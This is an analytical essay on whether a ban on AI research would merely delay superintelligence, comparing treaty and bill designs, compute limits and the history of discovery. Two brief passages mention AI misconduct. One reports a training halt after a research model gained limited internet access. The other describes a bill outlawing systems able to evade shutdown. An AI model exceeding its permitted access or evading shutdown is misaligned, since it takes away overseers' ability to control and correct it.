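# Would a ban on AI research only delay a discovery that is already close?

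## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A ban on AI research is a law prohibiting some kinds of AI research or training, with no end date unless the law states one. A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. Most people who propose a ban want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. Critics who accept the danger commonly object that a ban wouldn't help, because researchers who care enough about building superintelligence would continue without permission and make the missing discovery a little later. Some add that this discovery may be only one step away when the ban begins, in which case the delay would be short.

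People were already debating this objection around 2010, before today's AI. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter put the chance of death by AI at 75 percent or more but still thought it foolish to try to hold the technology back indefinitely through political or military struggle, because the effort would eventually fail. Another commenter doubted that a serious worldwide ban would delay AI by only a few years. This commenter argued that AI research is already hard, and that a ban would make funding, recruitment, collaboration and communication harder. The existing experts had worked in the open, so the authorities would know whom to watch, and new work would have to come from beginners. The commenter could easily imagine a ten-year delay, but thought the idea had a serious weakness, because governments might find the will for a ban only when the technology was so close that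 a ban would do more harm than good.

Set out as an argument, the objection looks like this:

1. Little work is left before the discovery.
2. Some researchers will continue after the ban.
3. Those researchers can finish without whatever the ban takes away.
4. So the ban changes only the date of the discovery.

Each premise is a factual claim about a particular ban at a particular time, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another. The easiest to accept is that some people will continue their research despite a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide ban, accept it on the book's website. In *Why a research ban?* they write that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. They also guess that making publication illegal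 would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. They offer no data for that figure, but even if it is right, the other 0.1 percent would be enough to make the premise true. The premise establishes very little, though, because the few who continue may succeed next year, in a lifetime, or not at all.

The premises don't justify the word "only" in the conclusion. If all three are true, the discovery will be made, but they don't establish who will make it or whether the world will be better prepared by then.

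### Slow, or close?

Some opponents and supporters of a ban agree that it probably wouldn't stop AI progress forever. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who argue for automating all work in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that barriers and bans “will only delay the inevitable”. Yudkowsky and Soares, who support a ban, write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that “AI research progress probably can’t be stopped completely.” They expect that, with enough time, researchers would find much more efficient methods or some rogue actor would defeat the ban. They still want a ban because they hope to use the time to produce much more intelligent human researchers through biotechnology. Those researchers might then manage the step to superintelligence safely.

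Both camps accept that a ban could delay AI. They disagree about how long the delay would last and whether it would be worth having. This is easy to miss because people readily go from "not forever" to "hardly at all". Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes this as a habit of mind: "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She allows that the diagnosis may be unfair to the people she has in mind, and for some of them it probably is. Someone who believes that almost no work remains has a good reason to expect a short delay, but that belief needs its own evidence.

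The question combines two claims. The slowing claim is that restrictions slow research but never stop it. The nearness claim is that only one breakthrough may be missing when the ban begins. A breakthrough here means a single discovery that makes much more capable AI possible, or makes it possible with far less computing power.

The slowing claim and the nearness claim can each be true without the other. If superintelligence is fifty years of work away, the slowing claim may still hold, but a ban that halved the speed of research would put the discovery a century off, and few people would call that a mere delay. If only one idea is missing, but nobody can test it without a computer far larger than any lawbreaker could assemble, the nearness claim is true, yet the discovery may not happen for as long as the ban holds.

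Even when nobody bans the research, a discovery that is close can still take years. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. One case cannot show how often such delays happen.

Remaining work is the research still needed for the discovery, measured in months at the pace before the ban. Remaining pace is the speed of research under the ban, as a fraction of its speed before. For example, six months of remaining work would take five years at a tenth of the old pace. The nearness claim is that remaining work is small, and the slowing claim is that remaining pace stays above zero.

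Supporters of a ban also do not claim to know how much work remains before AI can build its own successors. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "It could be one breakthrough. It could be five."

### Three things that “only delay” can mean

The plainest outcome is a later date: roughly the same discovery, by roughly the same sort of people, some years on.

A ban could also change who makes the discovery. If one country stops and its rivals do not, the discovery may come at almost the same time, but in a laboratory abroad. Under a worldwide ban, the most likely discoverers would be a secret state programme or an underground group. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without being noticed. Even so, "only a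 delay" would be a poor description of the ban's effect if the first superintelligence belonged to whoever was most willing to break the law.

The remaining possibility is that the discovery never happens. Grace argues that the world leaves many valuable technologies alone, such as human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. A defender of the “only delay” view can always answer that somebody will make the discovery eventually, but no evidence could count against that answer. To be testable, the claim needs a time horizon, such as “within ten years of the ban” or “before anyone knows how to make it safe”. If the discovery has not happened by then, the ban has prevented it for every purpose the horizon was meant to serve.

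### What a ban could take away

The hardest premise to judge is that committed researchers could still make the discovery. These are people who would keep working toward it even if the work became illegal or they lost funding or large computers. Their chances depend on what the work requires, so judging the premise takes some knowledge of how developers make AI now.

Developers train an AI model rather than writing out rules for it to follow. They build a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and feed it huge quantities of text, images and other material. When the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts these strengths, known as weights, to improve its performance. The weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides this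 work into stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then fits the model for use, for example by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics. Post-training needs less computing but a great deal of human labour.

Progress comes from more computing power, more and better data, and better algorithms. A ban has a very different grip on each.

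Computing power is the easiest to seize. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and by 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the common yardstick for AI chips, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision usual in training. One H100 would take more than 3,000 years to complete such a run, which is why developers use enormous data centres. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the largest known one, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

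The largest AI training runs would not be easy to conceal, because they need buildings that draw about as much power as a million American homes. Commenters in the older forum debates sometimes argued that AI would be trivial to conceal because computers and mathematics are cheap and widely available, which remains true of mathematics. But a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, as Peter Barnett notes, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Proposals for a ban therefore usually include a compute cap, a legal upper limit on training compute or on the number of AI chips that anyone may hold without monitoring.

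A finished model is much harder to take away. Peter Barnett says that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and that the weights of the top openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a ban begins after a capable model has spread, committed researchers will therefore still have it. He argues that if the model can do AI research itself, rules aimed at human researchers become much less effective.

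Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. This data is also hard to withdraw, because much of it comes from the public internet and the people who have collected it can keep their copies.

The most awkward case is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of roughly two- to sixfold a year, while the estimates that Peter Barnett collects run from threefold to sixtyfold. The difference matters for a compute cap. If a cap is set a thousand times below what a dangerous model needs today, a threefold yearly fall in that requirement would bring it down to the cap in a little over six years. A sixtyfold yearly fall would take about 20 months. Both figures assume that research continues at its old pace, which a ban on research, unlike a ban on large training runs, is meant to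 prevent. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Without any such restrictions, the loss of large computers might not slow the search for better algorithms by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations by the computing power used to develop them, and finds that even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that small computers benefit far less from such innovations. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gains of a decade at 22,000-fold, but at a very small scale, around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold.

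These results are compatible, because a researcher with a few chips may well find a better method but see little benefit from it until someone runs it on a large machine. A single 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the field's best-known breakthrough and the network design that nearly all leading models now use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, counted on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers from an older design. One discovery can therefore account for most of a decade's progress, so the fear that only one more is missing has some historical basis. But the size of that gain depended on large computers. A future breakthrough might depend on them too, in which case a compute cap would blunt it, but the cap would do little if the breakthrough made large computers unnecessary.

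To judge the claim about a particular ban, a reader needs answers to seven questions, in this order:

1. What does the ban forbid, and what does it leave open?
2. How near is the discovery, and could anyone tell?
3. How fast could committed researchers work under the ban?
4. How long a delay do those answers imply?
5. What did past restrictions do to discoveries that were close?
6. What should happen to a breakthrough that is one step away when the ban begins?
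7. What is the delay worth, and who gets there first?

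## What a ban would forbid, and what it would leave open

A ban can take away a researcher's funding, chips, colleagues, freedom to publish, or legal right to do the work. Published proposals differ widely in which of these they would remove, so the claim that committed researchers would carry on may be true of only some bans. A moratorium on new data centres, for instance, would leave AI research legal and most researchers in their jobs.

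The most detailed design goes much further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Peter Barnett, drafted a complete treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a commentary on its articles. The draft gives numbers and definitions, which most calls for a ban omit. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it.

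### The MIRI draft: limits on training and chips

The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from using those models, so they try only to prevent large modifications.

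The main limit was already below the compute used to train frontier models when it was written. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The limit was set low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms would make a model trained at the limit more capable over time.

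The treaty would also move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The chip limit supports the training limits by making large runs slow. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use FP8, a low-precision number format that roughly doubles an H100's speed, and that they run at half their maximum rate. These assumptions nearly cancel out, so 16 chips would do about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025, would take 200 years.

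A person with 16 chips, the most the treaty allows without monitoring, could finish a small training run in a week but could hardly train anything near the frontier. The treaty therefore limits model size severely but experiments much less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that about half of past innovations would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and the treaty allows twice that many unmonitored chips.

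Enforcement also gets harder as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For the smallest clusters, the treaty would therefore rely on people obeying the law or reporting those who don't.

### The MIRI draft: limits on research

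Even with chip limits, new ideas could still drive much progress, so the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this “controversial and normally a bad idea”, but they include it because better algorithms could undo a compute cap, either gradually or in a sudden jump with little warning.

Article VIII restricts improvements in training methods that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power it requires. It also restricts methods for training such AI outside monitored facilities, the design of more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

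A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which could not continue. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, supply chips for it, or help its researchers collaborate.

Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so the inventor of a new training method could not legally test it in a run larger than 16 chips could complete in a week. Smaller runs would not need approval and could be exempt from monitoring, but the research may still be prohibited.

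Article VIII extends beyond machine learning. The commentary mentions several other approaches that the coalition might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, including connectomics, which maps the wiring of brains, and "good old-fashioned AI", which builds programs from explicit rules and symbols. Scher and colleagues expect that these approaches would need far less computing power than today's methods, so chip controls would do little to stop them. They acknowledge that such a project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. This is the weakest part of the design for anyone who thinks the missing breakthrough lies outside current methods.

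Article IX deals with enforcement. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. The coalition could also track those people's employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

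Whether this is practical depends on how many people matter, and the commentary offers several counts:

- **Hundreds** of people are critical to frontier development. The evidence is thin: a common belief in the field, and a remark by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with an enormous computing budget.
- **About 5,000** people do technical work at the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in six model reports, which came to 2,708, and allowed for companies that publish no such list.
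- **About 70,000** people attend the top AI conferences.
- **Millions, perhaps tens of millions,** have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Two large governments could interview 5,000 people. But the people in the smallest group know how to run a huge training project, and that skill is of little use without the chips. If the missing piece is an idea that someone can test on a few machines, one of the 70,000 could find it, or a student who has never attended a conference. The low counts are reassuring only if the discovery needs experience that few people have.

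Scher and colleagues propose other measures alongside surveillance. They expect most researchers to want a legal, paid job, and they suggest starting with restrictions on funding and publication. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects. They accept that a state could abuse the power to track researchers, but think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

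In the United States, a ban on publication would also raise a constitutional question that the courts have not settled. Federal law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. The Supreme Court might have ruled on that doctrine in 1979, when a magazine planned to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

### Designs that limit hardware but not ideas

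Other proposals would control only the hardware. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Existing data centres could still train models, and research would stay legal.

An October 2026 working paper proposes a stricter version, the “hardwired pause”. For about ten years, AI would run on inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but cannot train a new one. People could still use AI, and researchers could keep their jobs and publish freely, but researchers would no longer have the hardware to turn a new method into a powerful model.

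Scher and colleagues describe one way to separate training from inference with existing hardware. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run a model, so slow connections between chips can permit inference and prevent training. However, a training method that needed much less communication would weaken this barrier, and a ban that restricted only hardware would leave people free to look for one. Article VIII of the MIRI draft therefore restricts such research.

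Governments could go further and remove the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would greatly lengthen breakout time, the time between deciding to break the ban and succeeding. The estimate assumes that superintelligence still needs large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because it lets people keep the benefits of today's AI.

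Under any of these hardware designs, researchers could still be paid to look for better algorithms and could publish their results openly in journals. The claim that a ban would only delay the discovery is most plausible in this case, at least for discoveries that can be made with small experiments.

### The superintelligence statement and the Sanders bill

Public calls for a ban often omit such details. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement includes no compute cap or list of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way such a prohibition could work in practice.

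The main attempt to put a ban into American law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the pause in the House bill would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the department was fully staffed and had made safety rules.

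The threshold in the Sanders pause is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the pause would have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which the treaty would have banned. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. But the pause would apparently forbid any further training of an existing large model, while the treaty would allow small amounts.

The bill appears to cover development but not research itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligent systems and does not mention studying, teaching or publishing algorithms. According to press reports, the bill would also forbid acquiring or distributing such systems (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026) and owning or funding them (HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, 2026).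 Because all these acts involve a system or money for one, someone who published a more efficient training method and built nothing with it would probably break no rule. A court might still decide that the last stages of a research project amounted to development.

The bill would, however, restrict some systems that fall short of superintelligence. HK01 reports that it would outlaw systems with warning signs such as the ability to evade shutdown or repeatedly improve themselves. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. This could deprive committed researchers of their best assistants. The MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, would let existing models keep running, partly because in August 2025 it was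 not clear that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, the bill's sponsors say in their release that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the treaty now allows more than its drafters intended by letting old models run.

What the ban would forbid also depends on how the law defines superintelligence. The one-page summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the press release for the bill as introduced mentions only AI that exceeds it across most domains. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, as NDTV reported in *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Such a model might already be illegal under the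 summary's wording.

A person working alone would face harsher penalties than an ordinary employee. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would set prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law. Staff without decision-making power would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The threat could deter people in the United States, but the bill would commit the government only to seeking agreements with other countries, so researchers abroad could continue their work.

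Some of the people whose work a ban would restrict support it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), quoted endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. A few endorsements cannot show how many of their colleagues would comply.

### What had stopped by December 2026

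OpenAI interrupted some of its own work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It described that halt in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and has since resumed training without live internet access.

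These pauses show that a leading developer can stop its largest projects at short notice. They are weak evidence of how committed researchers would respond to a ban, because only one company chose to stop, it did so briefly, and nobody's research became illegal.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies warned that AI capabilities might rapidly outrun people's ability to understand or control them. NDTV quotes the warning from Sanders, and it appears to come from the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. A thousand people would be about a fifth of the 5,000 Scher and colleagues counted, though the two figures may not cover the same group. The statement itself did not halt any work, and signing a warning is much easier than giving up a job.

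In December 2026, no American law prohibited research toward superintelligence or capped training compute. The Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee. A June 2026 executive order had created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov notes in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard adds that the Trump administration had ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

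Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, urged them to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new session. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. The president could also veto it.

The table compares the four designs by what a committed researcher could still do under each. Enforcement may not reach everything a design prohibits. The MIRI draft, for example, has no exemption for theoretical work, but no inspector can detect an idea that its author keeps private.

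| Activity | Data centre moratorium | Hardwired pause | Sanders and Casar bill | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private thought | Legal | Legal | Legal | May count as prohibited research, but out of reach |
| Small experiments | Legal | Legal, but only possible on chips that can train | Legal below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, unless they produce a forbidden system | No approval needed below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but illegal if the research is prohibited; hard to detect |
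| Publishing a better training method | Legal | Legal | Apparently legal | Illegal if the research is prohibited |
| Running existing models | Legal | Legal | Legal for released models, unless they show forbidden abilities | Legal, with monitoring of large clusters |
| Large training runs | Legal in existing data centres | Not possible on inference-only chips | Paused from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then only with government approval | Illegal above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, apart from authorised exceptions |

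## How near the discovery is, and whether anyone could tell

Nobody can directly measure how much work remains, because that would require knowing what the missing discovery is. People who think the discovery is close tend to argue from history. They say that discoveries usually arrive soon after they become possible, so if the ingredients of superintelligence already exist, someone must be about to combine them.

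### The case that discoveries arrive on time

The main evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the two sociologists had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

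Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of the light bulb that names 23 people who invented one before Edison. He concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once need explaining.

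Matthew Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in *The future of AI is already written*, the fullest recent version of the argument. They picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. They argue that people discover this tree and have little choice about its shape. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

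The essay's one example from AI is GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They also try to explain the exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They think prohibition fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. They put AI in this category because machines could in principle do any task. They accept that delay may be possible, but don't estimate how long it might last.

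### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) cannot contain a discovery that nobody has made. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because their compilers never surveyed ideas in general.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found a way to estimate how many possible discoveries are missed. In a 1979 study he counted 579 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one researcher. Of these, 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 26 had more. If many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who succeed should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. Simonton's counts fit one with an average of about 0.8 discoverers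 for each possible discovery. At that average, 19 percent of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 36 percent have one, and 45 percent have none. The last figure is an extrapolation, and real researchers copy and race each other, so their chances are not independent. Still, a long list of multiples is compatible with a great many missed discoveries.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what a ban could do. If a discovery would have five independent discoverers on average, the chance that nobody makes it is below 1 percent. If a ban cuts research effort to a tenth, the average falls to 0.5, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery in the same period rises to 61 percent.

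In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton describes discoveries as virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The inevitability argument tends to omit the second condition. A ban leaves most of the knowledge in place but tries to remove the investigators.

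A case from 2026 shows how much attention can matter. On 31 August Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted two cryptic words online. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, people at OpenAI took them to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward each. The next day OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to work on a set of problems. A week later it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which Alpöge and a colleague had been quietly working on for a year. Ogburn and Thomas collected near-simultaneous discoveries like this one, but this one happened because a rich company was free to respond to a rumour with a large, immediate effort. Under a ban, no company could lawfully do that for AI research.

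The GPT-4 example has a similar weakness. Two years is a short gap, but OpenAI was working legally and with plenty of money during that time. Barnett and colleagues also measure the gap from when the chips became available. By then the transformer had been public for three years, and without it, finding a use for the chips might have taken much longer. Their example even supports the case for a compute cap. If GPT-4 could not exist until there was enough computing power, a government could have prevented it by withholding that power.

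Luke Drago replies to the essay in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He also argues that people's choices sped AI up. Google published the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable, donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. Drago believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer, but nobody can check this.

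His ancient examples are weak evidence because they come from societies where few people worked on any given problem and news travelled slowly. His stronger objection is that the essay begins with a claim about technology in general and later narrows it to technologies that give a decisive advantage. If people leave a technology undeveloped, the claim's defenders can always say that the advantage was not decisive. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they defined a decisive advantage beforehand, as a large, quick one with no substitute. But that answer assumes that whoever builds superintelligence gains from it, and supporters of a ban think the builder would die along with everyone else.

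### Discoveries that came late

Finding out how promptly inventions arrive would require looking at inventions in general and asking when each first became possible. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, has tried this with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most of the inventions he examined could not have come much earlier, though a few could. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so flight was feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which the blog counts as only just late.

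An invention that comes soon after it becomes possible can still take a decade or two. The flying machine came about fifteen years after it became possible, which is soon by the standards of the history of technology. Yet nobody had forbidden flying machines, and that gap is still longer than the delay many supporters of an AI ban hope for.

Some ideas took longer to be recognized. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists paid them almost no attention until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reported the same results. Mendel's laws are a famous example of multiple discovery, though they had already been in print for 34 years.

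Backpropagation, the method for working out how much to adjust each weight in a neural network, had a similar history. Seppo Linnainmaa published its mathematical core in 1970 and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, but it caught on only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it again in 1986. Neural networks then stayed at the margins of AI until about 2012, when researchers had faster chips and far more data.

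The wheeled suitcase, a popular example of an obvious idea that nobody had, is a poor guide to AI. According to Quartz, casters existed in the nineteenth century, but for a long time people who could afford to fly could also afford a porter. There was little demand for wheeled suitcases until mass air travel came and porters disappeared. Jason Crawford (2022) argues that an invention needs both technical possibility and demand. Many customers want more capable AI, so a lack of demand is unlikely to delay it.

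A closer parallel might be the flying shuttle, a weaving device invented in 1733. On his blog, The Roots of Progress, Crawford cites the historian Anton Howes, who found no technical, economic, legal or social barrier to inventing it earlier. Apparently nobody had thought of it. But elsewhere on the blog, Crawford warns that a historian must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as an obstacle before saying that an invention could have come earlier, since one minor detail can hold it up.

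The historical record favours the view that once a valuable invention is possible, someone in an open field will usually make it within years or decades. But to conclude that superintelligence is one step away, we would also need to know that everything except that step is already in place. History cannot show whether this is true, and experts disagree about it.

### How far experts think there is to go

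On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI that can build its own successors, a nearer target than superintelligence, could be one breakthrough away or five. They give no probabilities, and a breakthrough has no standard size, so their guess mostly reflects ignorance.

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he doubts that large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude will ever become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, built on what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

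Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, which in his view all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used it to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars without working out how it makes this possible, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

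Byrnes guesses that this kind of AI could be trained to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that in about 15 days. The run would need approval under the treaty, but chip controls alone would not prevent it. His guess depends on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and other researchers who have tried to compare brains with chips have reached very different answers.

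Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models cannot, getting to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He reads the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* as putting millions of person-years into the same gap. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years. The top AI companies' technical staff, about 5,000 people, would need 200 years to do one million, and *AI 2027* covers the gap only because AI systems do most of the research. A small underground group might therefore complete the research if Byrnes is right, but under the higher estimate it would need a great deal of AI labour.

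Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because of how the new AI would learn. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to reach human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned Go without studying human games. Nearly all the difficulty would come before the system could do anything people cared about. After that, its developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it, and if they got stuck they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

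Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away and admits that nobody knows, so he isn't claiming that superintelligence is close. He expects the discovery to look distant until it is almost finished. If he is right, a government could start a ban with twenty years of work remaining or with six months, and the published research might look much the same in either case.

### Objections to Byrnes

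In the comments on Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects weaker and less efficient versions of any new paradigm to come first, probably combined with language models and run on enormous clusters. He thinks somebody will use a much bigger machine to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. If he is right, there would be some warning, and large computers would matter for longer than Byrnes believes.

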